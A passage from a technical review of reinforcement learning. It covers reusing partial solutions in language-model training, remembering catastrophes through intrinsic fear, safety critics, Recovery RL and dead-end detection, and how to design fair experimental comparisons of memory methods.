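### Restarting language models from partial solutions

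A language model is easy to reset to a stored state. Its state is the text so far, so an algorithm can restore it by supplying the first part of an earlier answer. This is useful on hard problems, where GRPO learns nothing from a group if every answer in it is wrong. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups of eight.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a model until they had one correct answer to each hard problem. They cut each answer at several points and trained the model both on the original problems and on completing the partial solutions. The model trains only on the continuations it writes, not on the partial solutions it is given. This avoids pushing it towards text it would almost never write, which had made other ways of reusing old answers unstable.

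They proved that a policy that is best on this mixture is also best on the original problems. The proof assumes that the stored answers are correct and that some policy the network can represent would produce all of them. A best policy can then both finish the partial solutions and solve the problems from scratch. They also constructed a case in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer for ordinary training, but polynomially for training from partial solutions. As in the work of Salimans and Chen, the model learns the last steps first.

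With equal computation, including that used to find the stored answers, the method reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, which first trained the model to copy the stored answers. It ended with more than three times the accuracy on the original training problems and 12% higher single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025.

Training only on partial solutions also improved performance on the full problems, even though the model had never practised their opening steps. This transfer depends on shared weights, so a tabular learner could not show it. Shared weights had the opposite effect in the apple example of Wołczyk and colleagues, where they erased a skill.

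*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the partial solution given as a hint during training. A fixed hint makes problems too easy as the model improves, and groups of all-correct answers provide no training signal, like groups of all-wrong ones. The spread of rewards in a group is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is largest at 50%. The algorithm lengthens the hints when success falls below 50% and shortens them when it rises above. It gives somewhat longer hints on harder problems and removes all hints over roughly the last fifth of training.

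On hard mathematics problems not used in training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with the same training compute, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 1.6 times. The comparison excludes the compute used to set the initial hint length and estimate each problem's difficulty.

The methods above start from answers that turned out well. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found that openings taken from incorrect answers substantially lower a model's performance, which suggests that a model also needs practice recovering from a bad start. *DenoiseRL* (2026) trains models to recover from noisy openings. *Re²* (2026) cuts the model's own answers at a random point in the first 80%, whether or not they were going well. The model writes several continuations from each cut and learns when to continue and when to start over.

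### Restarting from the scenes of earlier failures

Ferguson and Law (2018) used a similar method for a simulated car in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*. They trained an agent to drive to a target while avoiding walls and a second car that moved at random, but it still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected that it was forgetting about crashes as these became rarer, so they saved the starting state of every episode and added it to a "catastrophe buffer" if the episode ended with a negative reward. Each new episode then began from a state in this buffer with probability p.

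The agent drove more cautiously and its value estimates changed noticeably, but its average reward did not improve. Ferguson and Law give no figures for the reward or the number of crashes, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the restarts reduced forgetting.

Average reward is a poor way to detect such an effect here. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. If it crashed in 1% of episodes and otherwise reached the target, eliminating every crash would raise its average only from 0.98 to 1, ignoring small penalties for driving over certain areas. Slightly more hesitation could cancel that gain by making the agent miss the target in some episodes.

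The choice of restart point may also have weakened the method. The start of an episode can be long before the crash, and because the other car moves at random, the same start may lead to an uneventful drive. Some starting states probably entered the buffer only through bad luck. Saving a state a few seconds before each collision would give the agent more practice at the decisions that matter. Kompella and colleagues similarly stored the seconds of driving around each excursion from the track. Unlike their replay, resetting to a saved state would let the agent try a different action and see whether it prevents the crash.

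## Learning to recognise danger from past catastrophes

The last moments before a crash can also serve as training examples for a danger detector. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method adds a second network to DQN, trained to recognise the states that precede catastrophes. The network's output lowers the agent's value estimates for entering those states.

### How intrinsic fear works

The designer specifies which states count as catastrophes. The algorithm has to recognise one only after the agent has entered it, and works as follows:

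1. The agent plays as an ordinary DQN and stores its transitions in a replay buffer.
2. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm copies the k states before it into a permanent danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius.
3. After each step, the algorithm trains the second network, F, on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.
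4. It trains the DQN towards a target that includes a penalty:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from 0 early in training. If the episode ends at s′, the target is r − λ.

A permanent buffer stays small enough to keep because catastrophes are rare. With a radius of 5, a thousand catastrophes take up only 5,000 places. Half of F's training data consists of dangerous states, however long ago the last catastrophe was.

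The DQN's own estimates for dangerous states can still drift once its replay buffer no longer covers them. But when the agent returns to them, F penalizes it several steps before a crash, so the DQN can relearn the danger without another catastrophe.

Training on equal halves also makes F's scores much higher than the true risk. If a state makes up a share d of the danger buffer and a share q of the safe buffer, a perfectly trained F gives it a score of

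d / (d + q)

Suppose Hazard leads to a ledge where 1% of visits end in disaster, and the fear radius is one step. The danger buffer then contains only the ledge. If the ledge makes up 1% of the safe buffer, its score is 1/1.01, or 0.99. With λ = 40, the agent receives a penalty of 39.6 on each visit, whereas a penalty based on the true 1% risk would be 0.4.

### What the guarantee covers

Such large penalties could make the agent give up a good policy, so Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it could lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in the danger zone. The best policy for the penalized task then earns, on average, at most λε less per step than that optimal policy.

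The proof is short. In the penalized task, the original optimal policy receives a penalty of at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so its average reward falls by at most λε. The best policy for the penalized task has at least as high an average reward in that task, and removing the penalties can only raise its average reward.

With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. Once ε reaches 0.025, the limit is 1, the whole range of possible rewards, so the theorem no longer restricts the loss. ε could easily be that large in Adventure Seeker, the toy game where Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40, because its highest-reward positions are right beside a cliff.

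The theorem compares optimal policies, so it does not apply to a DQN that has learned the penalized task imperfectly. It also bounds only the loss of reward and does not guarantee fewer catastrophes.

A second theorem allows for errors in F and bounds the resulting loss. The bound shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows. The proof limits F's error rate to about 3,200 × D/N, where D measures the flexibility of the classifier. With D = 100, this limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until F has trained on more than 320,000 examples. The theorem also assumes that the examples come from the states the learned policy visits. In practice, F trains on equal numbers of danger and safe states, many of them collected by earlier policies.

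### Results and missing comparisons

In Adventure Seeker, a player moves left or right on a slope and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 of the slope's width, plus random noise of about the same size. DQN quickly learned to turn back in time, but with further training it began always moving right. With a fear radius of 5, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling within 14 runs of the game.

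Experiments on Cart-Pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, showed why the radius matters. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, F detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. When Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20, intrinsic fear far outperformed DQN. However, a wider radius weakens the guarantee, because more states count as dangerous and ε can rise.

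They also tested three Atari games, with a radius of 5, λ = 0.5 and every lost life labelled as a catastrophe.

| Game | Reward compared with DQN | Catastrophes compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About the same |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Much higher; DQN scored zero | Not the main difference |

*Freeway* gives no evidence about forgetting, because DQN never crossed the road in the few thousand episodes allowed and so had no success to forget. The fear penalty probably helped by giving the agent something to learn from before its first reward.

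The toy-problem experiments have a different confound. When a player fell in Adventure Seeker, DQN's target was the last reward, while the fear agent's target was up to 40 lower. The fear agent therefore had a much stronger signal that falling was bad, as well as a memory of danger. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty alone would stop working once the falls had left the replay buffer. This is supported by the Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues penalized but did not block, which kept causing catastrophes. But the experiments did not test a DQN with the same penalty for falling and no fear model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from memory.

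Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent needs a danger zone because replaying catastrophic states more often had not helped by itself. They give no figures for that test, so it is weak evidence against oversampling, especially as reserving a small share of the replay buffer reduced excursions in *Gran Turismo*.

### Other ways to use a danger detector

Intrinsic fear changes the agent's value estimates, but the agent still uses them to choose its own actions. Other detectors can block an action or switch to another policy.

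| Method | Labels it needs | What it estimates | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | Catastrophic states | Whether the state resembles those before a catastrophe | The Q-learning target |
| Safety function | A reward level that counts as fatal | The lowest reward to come if a backup policy takes over | Which actions the agent may explore |
| Safety critic | Failure states | The chance of a later failure, discounted for delay | Which actions the agent may take |
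| Recovery RL | Failure states, with examples collected beforehand | The same chance | When a recovery policy takes over |
| Dead-end detection | Good and bad final outcomes | The lowest achievable chance of a bad outcome | A limit on each action's probability, or a warning |

The safety function is the oldest of these methods. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) present it in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* as a way to explore the controls of an industrial plant without damaging it. Before the agent tries an action, the function estimates the worst reward that would follow if a backup policy then took over. The backup policy can be an existing controller or one learned from recorded data.

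The test system was a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but can cause a damaging hum. With fuel above 0.5, the hum grows at every step, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 at a time. When fuel is 0.9 and the hum is 0.8, the reward is about 3.2, near the maximum of 4. Yet even if the controller then cuts fuel at every step, the hum grows almost tenfold and passes the fatal level. A detector based only on the current reward would miss this danger.

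The agent explored most of the safe region without a fatal step, and the data were good enough to learn the optimal policy. A backup policy based on only 324 recorded transitions was weaker, so the safety function rejected some actions too early and the agent explored less. The turbine has only two state variables, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with camera images. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the problem of weak backup policies by training an additional one, which enlarges the region the agent can treat as safe.

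### Safety critics

A safety critic learns the probability of failure in much the same way as Q-learning learns a return. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, set its target to 1 in a failure state and otherwise to

γ × (estimated risk of the next state and action)

The discount γ plays a similar role to the fear radius. With γ = 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk score of 0.7⁵, or 0.17. The agent rejects actions whose score exceeds a limit. If it finds no action below the limit, it takes the action with the lowest score.

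The critic first trains on an easier task where failures are tolerable, then restrains the agent on a harder one. A simulated four-legged robot fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as with SAC alone. A simulated hand dropped a cube less often than with any other method, but SAC learned to rotate it better. An agent took more risk when the limit was higher, walking around two lava pits with a limit of 0.05 and between them with a limit of 0.2.

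Srinivasan and colleagues avoided training the critic on every past failure. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, so even a cautious move may come just before a reckless one and a fall. A critic trained on this data can learn to rate the cautious move as dangerous. They therefore trained it on a separate, smaller buffer of recent episodes from the restrained policy. Intrinsic fear keeps its danger buffer permanently and has no such safeguard, so it can treat a state as dangerous because of mistakes the agent no longer makes.

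*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate risk. Training raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the buffer, so unfamiliar actions tend to look more dangerous. Across five simulated tasks with four seeds each, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward.

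Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to zero, because the critic starts untrained and needs examples of failures to learn to recognise danger. Stricter limits also slowed the agent's progress on the task.

### Recovery RL

Collecting examples of failure beforehand can reduce the number the agent has to cause itself. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic on such examples and adds a recovery policy whose only aim is to reduce risk. The task policy proposes each action, but the recovery policy acts instead if the critic's risk estimate is above a limit.

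The task policy then trains as though its own proposed action had produced the result. Without this relabelling, it would not learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous action, and in tests without it, the policy rarely completed the task.

In six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per safety violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot steering around obstacles, its ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, though with only three seeds. In a task that involved lifting a block without toppling others, performance fell sharply without training on the examples collected in advance. It fell much less when the detector and recovery policy did not keep learning during the task. The agent did well with 1,000 example transitions instead of 20,000, but worse with fewer than 1,000.

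Detecting danger prevents a failure only if the agent can respond well. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which suggests that the critic had often detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. The choice of recovery policy mattered most in the two block-lifting tasks, where a policy that planned with a learned model did much better than a model-free one.

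### Dead ends

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which every course of action leads to a bad outcome. The agent may take many more steps before reaching that outcome, so the final state alone gives little indication of where things went wrong.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. They trained a Q-network with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discounting. If its estimates are correct, −Q(s, a) is the probability of death after treatment a, even with the best possible care afterwards. A policy is secure, in their terms, if

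π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to unavoidable death, an agent following this rule may choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule does little to prevent rare disasters. If Hazard's disasters were deaths, an agent could still choose Hazard 99% of the time.

The records covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. To keep deaths from being too rare in training, each batch of 64 included two final transitions from patients who died, drawn from a separate buffer. A second network estimated the chance of recovery as a check. Sampling deaths more often than they occur can exaggerate a treatment's risk, as replaying disasters did. Fatemi and colleagues flagged danger using thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, rather than the theoretical value of −1.

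Among patients held out from training, the networks identified 2.7% of those who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If these rates apply to the whole group, the networks flagged about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived. Many alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low, because survivors far outnumber patients who die.

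The survivors were certainly not in dead ends. The records can't show whether another treatment would have saved the patients who died. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its warnings. They say it should not be used on its own to decide treatment.

### Why false alarms persist

An agent that wrongly predicts an action is dangerous will avoid it and never get the evidence that would correct the prediction. If it makes the opposite error, it will try the action, and the outcome will correct it.

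In the version where Hazard usually gives a reward of 5, it is the best action, and its true disaster rate is 1%. If a detector permanently blocks any action once disasters make up more than 5% of its outcomes, a disaster in the first 19 tries puts Hazard's observed rate above the limit, and the agent never tries it again. This happens to about 17% of agents, and each then receives an average of 0.95 less reward per episode by choosing Safe.

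This problem is milder with intrinsic fear because it doesn't forbid visits. If a more skilled agent crosses the ledge safely many times, the ledge takes up more of the safe buffer and the ledge's score falls. If the agent stays away, other states fill the safe buffer and the score moves closer to 1.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that Recovery RL gives false alarms. Its critic estimates the risk under the agent's current behaviour, so a poor task policy can make a manageable state look dangerous. They compare this to a learner driver who goes off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises on one again. Their version estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over and stays in control, and is designed to block only actions that lead to dead ends.

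They tested both on simulated robots that had to reach a target without entering unsafe areas. The table gives the return after training and the number of safety violations during it.

| Task | Return, Recovery RL | Return, dead-end version | Violations, Recovery RL | Violations, dead-end version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
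| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

In three tasks, the dead-end version earned far more reward with fewer violations. SAC without a detector had between 1,642 and 31,450 violations. The dead-end version's safety advantage was less consistent after training. On CarGoal1, its final policy had violations in 9.1% of test episodes, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

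Zhang and colleagues also tested for false alarms more directly, by attaching each detector to a policy already trained with SAC. On StaticEnv, this policy broke the rules in 4.3% of episodes without a detector and in none of 500 episodes with either detector. But Recovery RL took control on 41.7% of steps and the dead-end version on 0.9%, so nearly all of Recovery RL's interventions were unnecessary.

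The dead-end version raises fewer false alarms, but it can't correct the rest, because Zhang and colleagues froze its detector before the task began. They also assume an environment without randomness in their proof that this version blocks only what it should. In a random environment, almost any state might carry some risk, so the choice of limit matters again.

### Recent attempts to allow more exploration

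Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued to seek ways for agents to remember danger without avoiding too much. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), an agent with a memory module learned from a few examples to avoid states that end an episode, even though those states gave little sign of danger. Lowering the fear threshold produced behaviour that the paper compares to generalized anxiety disorder.

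*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits the average level of fear instead of forbidding fear at any step. The agent can pass briefly through a state it considers dangerous, and may discover that the state is safe, but it can't stay in such states for long.

Another approach is to explore where the risk estimates are uncertain. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid where a short path occasionally had a very high cost and a long path always had an acceptable one. An existing risk-averse agent sometimes took neither path and never reached the goal. They attribute this to too little exploration of the long path, which left the agent overestimating its cost.

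The method trains several networks to estimate cost. Where their estimates differ, the agent explores as though the cost were near the low end of the range. If experience then shows that the cost is high, the estimates converge and the agent stops going there. In the grid, this agent found the long path. The method also improved the balance between reward and cost in two robot-navigation tasks and a building-energy simulation.

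Optimism is harder to justify when a single mistake is irreversible. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), looser safety thresholds on a cart-pole task let the agent explore more but made exploration far more dangerous. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) formalises the conflict between exploration and safety in two negative results. Plaut studies an agent that can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar, while other work lets the agent ask a mentor for help.

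An agent may need many tries to learn from experience that an alarm was false. To be 95% confident that an action's risk is below 1%, it needs 299 harmless tries in a row. It can make those tries safely in a simulator by resetting to the suspected state each time, but on a real road any of them could cause a crash.

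## Designing a fair comparison

A method that keeps rare states usually also changes other things about training. It may give the agent more memory, more updates, a harsher penalty for crashing or access to saved simulator states. Its designers may also have tuned it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Any of these could explain a better score, so an experiment has to hold them constant to show that keeping those particular states helped.

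### Successes, disasters, both or neither

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more changes. Here, that means comparing four versions of the same agent that reserve memory for high-reward states, catastrophic states, both, or neither.

The three-action task shows why all four are necessary. Suppose the ordinary buffer has lost its Hazard disasters. A reserve for disasters restores them at their true frequency, and a reserve for successes raises wins to 40% of the remembered Gamble outcomes.

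| Reserved memory | Estimate for Gamble | Estimate for Hazard | Choice | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | Hazard | 0.97 |
| Successes | 4 | 3 | Gamble | 1 |
| Disasters | 1 | 0.97 | Safe | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0.97 | Gamble | 1 |

Remembering disasters raises the mean reward by 1.03 if the agent has no memory reserved for successes, but has no effect if it does. Comparing only "both" with "none" would therefore suggest that the memory is almost useless. Comparing only "successes" with "none" would suggest that remembering successes does no harm, although it lowers the reward by 1 point per episode when the agent also remembers disasters.

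All four versions need the same total memory, for example 100,000 transitions. Each reserve could hold 1,000 of these and supply 2 of the 32 transitions in each batch. In a version without that reserve, the ordinary buffer would use the space and supply the 2 transitions instead. The researchers should define successes and disasters before training and store equally long sequences for both, since the steps that lead up to an event matter.

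### Controls for other explanations

The four versions can't show why a reserve helps. Each of the following controls removes one possible reason.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the method still does better |
|---|---|
| Fill the reserves with random past sequences | Any old data would have helped |
| Use a much larger ordinary buffer | The agent only needed a longer history |
| Apply the catastrophe penalty without the memory | The harsher penalty made the difference |
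| Give the ordinary agent as many updates | The agent only needed more training |
| Replay notable events more often, but let the buffer evict them | Frequent replay was enough |

Random sequences should be as old as the events they replace. Most disasters happen early in training, when the agent still performs poorly, so a random sample of its whole history would be newer on average and come from better policies. The experimenter can avoid this by taking each random sequence from the episode just before the disaster.

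The larger buffer should hold at least as many disasters as the reserve does. If each disaster takes up ten steps, a reserve of 1,000 places holds 100 disasters. An ordinary buffer of a million transitions holds the same number when one step in 10,000 is a disaster. A method that only matches this buffer may still be useful, because it needs a tenth of the memory. Panahi and colleagues designed Endpoint Replay to match larger buffers with less memory, and compared it with ordinary buffers 10 to 50 times as large.

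Endpoint Replay learns from ten-step jumps, and longer steps can speed up learning by themselves. It was therefore also compared with an ordinary small buffer that used ten-step targets, and it still did better.

The penalty control matters most for danger detectors, but the experiments on intrinsic fear did not include it. Another comparison could keep the detector but have its danger buffer discard examples as quickly as the replay buffer does. If the agent then starts crashing again, the benefit came from storing the examples permanently.

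The control in the last row would separate the two effects of Kompella and colleagues' event tables, longer storage and guaranteed replay.

A memory can also improve an agent indirectly by changing what data it collects. To measure only the memory's effect on learning, an experimenter can train every version of the agent on the same recorded experience, much as Saxena and Scheinker trained theirs on a fixed set of transitions. Experiments in which the agent collects its own data are still necessary, because the cycle of avoiding, forgetting and repeating a disaster arises only when the agent's policy determines that data.

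### Matching what each agent receives

Environment steps are a better measure of experience than episodes. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that better agents survive longer in many Atari games, so a fixed number of episodes gives them more data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* of an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finishes in 100. If experience were counted in episodes, the explorer would seem to have learned much faster by the second episode. Researchers should count every step, including those spent on restarts, retries and collecting examples beforehand. They should also state whether they are counting agent steps or frames, because an Atari agent that repeats each action for four frames takes only 50 million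 steps in 200 million frames.

The best method can depend on the length of training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared seven algorithms on an Atari benchmark that limits training to 100,000 steps. The dueling network, a 2016 variant of DQN that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, performed best, with a median score 23% of the way from random to human play. Three later methods that learn the whole distribution of returns scored between 5% and 9%, although methods of this type had performed best at 200 million frames. Prioritized replay scored 8%.

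A benchmark that collects only 100,000 transitions can't test retention in a standard replay buffer with room for a million. At the end of training, the buffer is still 90% empty and has discarded nothing. A test of retention has to collect several times as many transitions as the buffer can hold.

Memory includes the replay buffer, lookup tables, saved game states and a detector's own examples. Updates to a second network, such as a detector or a discriminator, also count.

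Reset access is harder to match because an agent either has it or doesn't. If the new method restarts from stored catastrophic states, a fair comparison has the baseline agent restart equally often from randomly chosen stored states. For language models, researchers should also specify what they restore. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes between resuming the text generator's exact state, feeding the earlier text back in, and restoring a checkpoint of the environment. Feeding the text back in doesn't undo an agent's edits to files.

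Catastrophe labels can enter an experiment unnoticed. In Atari games with several lives, some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life. The learning target then contains no future reward, so the agent learns that dying is bad. Machado and colleagues list Schaul and colleagues' work on prioritized replay among the studies that did this. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that two widely used libraries, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, end episodes at a lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. In Castro's tests with DQN, the setting had a large effect on scores. A danger detector built in one library could therefore have an advantage or disadvantage against a baseline from another, regardless of what either retains.

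Time limits can cause a similar error. If the code treats a time limit as the end of the task, it gives the last state no future value, just as it would after a fatal crash. In a task with positive rewards, the agent then learns that surviving until the limit is like dying. Patterson and colleagues recommend using the estimated value of the last state instead, or discarding that transition.

Two implementations of the same algorithm may not be equivalent. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. They also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, and two of the three outcomes they tested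 reversed.

The safest design is a single program in which the experimenter can switch the memory on and off. Patterson and colleagues suggest, for example, adding a new replay buffer to both DQN and A3C and comparing each modified algorithm only with its original version. Comparing the modified DQN with the original A3C would mix the buffer's effect with the effects of every other difference between the two algorithms.

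### Tuning and the choice of baselines

Reinforcement learning algorithms have many settings that can strongly affect their results. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that randomness in the environments and variation between runs make reported improvements hard to interpret. Tuning one method more than another makes them even harder to interpret.

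Trying more settings raises the best score even if the settings make no difference. Suppose the average score for each setting has a standard error of 3 points. The best of 6 equally good settings will look about 4 points better than it is, and the best of 100 will look about 7.5 points better. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same number of settings for every algorithm. If the new method has three step sizes and two sizes of reserve to test, the ordinary agent should get six step sizes. The researchers then rerun the chosen setting with new seeds and report only those results.

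Each of the four factorial versions needs its own tuning. A step size chosen for an agent with both reserves may be wrong for one with neither, and the comparison would then exaggerate the value of the memory. In one of their environments, Panahi and colleagues tuned the step size for the large ordinary buffer and used the same value for every agent. This favoured the large buffer, which makes Endpoint Replay's coming close to it more impressive. The results are weaker evidence against the small ordinary buffers, which didn't get their own tuning either.

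Patterson and colleagues show that neglecting a baseline can change the result of a comparison. They retested a published comparison of SAC and DDPG on a simulated running robot. Examples in SAC's code began with 10,000 random actions, a phase the original paper had not mentioned. Adding it brought SAC's average score close to the published one. When they tuned DDPG properly and left out the random phase for both methods, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

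Researchers should tune a method on different tasks from those used to report its results. The creators of the Atari benchmark chose settings on five games and then tested on the rest, but Machado and colleagues found that later researchers did not always follow this practice. For a memory method, the tuning tasks should also contain rare successes and disasters, or researchers may choose a reserve too small to matter.

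The choice of test games can also decide the result. Castro shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically depending on which games are used. Korkmaz adds that the creators of the 100,000-step benchmark picked games on which either their own algorithm or Rainbow did well.

Researchers should compare a new method with the closest earlier method of the same kind. The DrQ paper, which added image augmentation to the dueling network, reported an 82% improvement over a version of Rainbow but did not include the plain dueling network. Korkmaz compared the two with the same settings and found that DrQ's published score was only 11% higher than the plain network's. The plain network also beat a later reimplementation of DrQ by 15%.

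| New method | Closest earlier method | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rule | Event tables or coverage | Random sample of all past experience |
| Sampling rule | Prioritized replay | Uniform replay |
| Imitation of successes | Self-imitation | Extra training on random past episodes |
| Memory lookup | Neural episodic control | The same lookup with average returns |
| Return to stored states | Go-Explore | Restarts from random stored states |
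| Danger detector | Intrinsic fear or Recovery RL | The penalty alone |

Patterson and colleagues also recommend reference agents that set a lower and an upper limit on performance. A random agent shows what score is possible without learning. An agent given information the others lack, such as the true probability of each disaster, shows how much the others could improve. For Saxena and Scheinker, the sampling rule that used labels for the rare area served as this upper reference.

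### Adding chance with sticky actions

An agent can do well in a predictable environment by memorizing one good sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the histories it has tried and follows the best one found so far, occasionally acting at random to look for improvements. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

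The next experiment added sticky actions, which gave the game a 0.25 chance at each frame of repeating the previous action. After 50 million frames of training, sticky actions lowered the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in *Asterix* and from 673 to 687 in *Space Invaders*.

The Brute averaged over different outcomes in these tests, so lucky results probably did not cause the failure. It treats each complete history as a separate state, and with sticky actions a long history almost never repeats. An episodic memory that recognises similar situations could avoid this problem, so the Brute is a useful lower limit for such methods.

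Other kinds of randomness are less suitable than sticky actions. If the agent only waits for a random time at the start, the rest of the game stays predictable and a memorizing agent can still succeed. Replacing some actions with random ones can itself cause disasters, as in *Q\*bert*, where one wrong hop can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can often prevent such a fall by changing its choice in time. An experiment on catastrophes should still measure how often a good policy fails under the added randomness, because no memory can prevent those failures.

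Sticky actions mostly disturb timing. If the agent holds each choice for four frames, the chance that the choice never takes effect is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. A method can therefore do well with sticky actions and still fail when a reward was due to luck.

### Tasks that expose misleading memories

A direct test of how luck affects a method uses two tasks with the same average rewards. In one, Gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1, and in the other it always gives 1. If the method chooses Gamble more often in the random version, lucky wins have biased its choices. The same tasks could test whether it helps Endpoint Replay to gradually reduce the extra weight on good outcomes to zero during training, as Panahi and colleagues suggest.

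A task with small, easy rewards tests whether a memory of successes keeps the agent from finding larger ones. One example is the maze with two apples near the start and gold far away, which becomes harder as the gold is moved further away. Machado and colleagues note that some Atari agents get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore the main goal. Since the loop can earn a high score, the experimenter should also record whether the agent ever reaches the goal.

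A third task makes a disaster impossible for a while and then possible again. For example, the agent learns to avoid a bridge that can collapse, a gate closes the bridge, and later the gate reopens. An ordinary buffer of 100,000 transitions will have evicted every collapse 100,000 steps after the gate closes. Closing the gate for 50,000, 200,000 and a million steps would show whether failures begin once the old disasters are gone. The gate also makes the absence equally long for every agent. Without it, a cautious agent would go longer between disasters than a reckless one and so face a harder test of memory.

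The last task changes the rewards so that old memories become misleading. Suppose Hazard now always gives a reward of 3, making it the best action. If stored disasters still make up 10% of the updates to Hazard's value, the agent values it at −17.3 and keeps avoiding it, however many harmless outcomes it adds to memory. The opposite change, in which a safe action becomes dangerous, tests whether old successes delay the agent's response.

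Patterson and colleagues recommend small diagnostic tasks like these, which isolate one property and have an outcome the researcher can predict. They also warn that a new task may contain errors or favour the new method by accident, so researchers should then test on established benchmarks.

### A benchmark for replacing old memories

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that have to replace what they remember. It tests the memory a network carries from one step to the next within an episode, not a replay buffer, but the distinction between keeping and updating information applies to both.

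In the Endless T-Maze, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to use it to choose between left and right at the end. The next corridor has a new signal, which makes the old one useless. A single corridor therefore tests only whether the agent can retain a signal, while several also test whether it can replace an old signal with a new one. Corridors have either a fixed length or random lengths up to a maximum.

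The comparison covers four kinds of memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that learn what to keep and forget. Fast and Forgetful Memory lets old traces fade according to a set pattern. Stable Hadamard Memory learns which parts of a memory matrix to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer that stores its earlier internal states. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for corridors of up to ten steps, with testing under the same conditions as training.

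| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | GTrXL | No memory |
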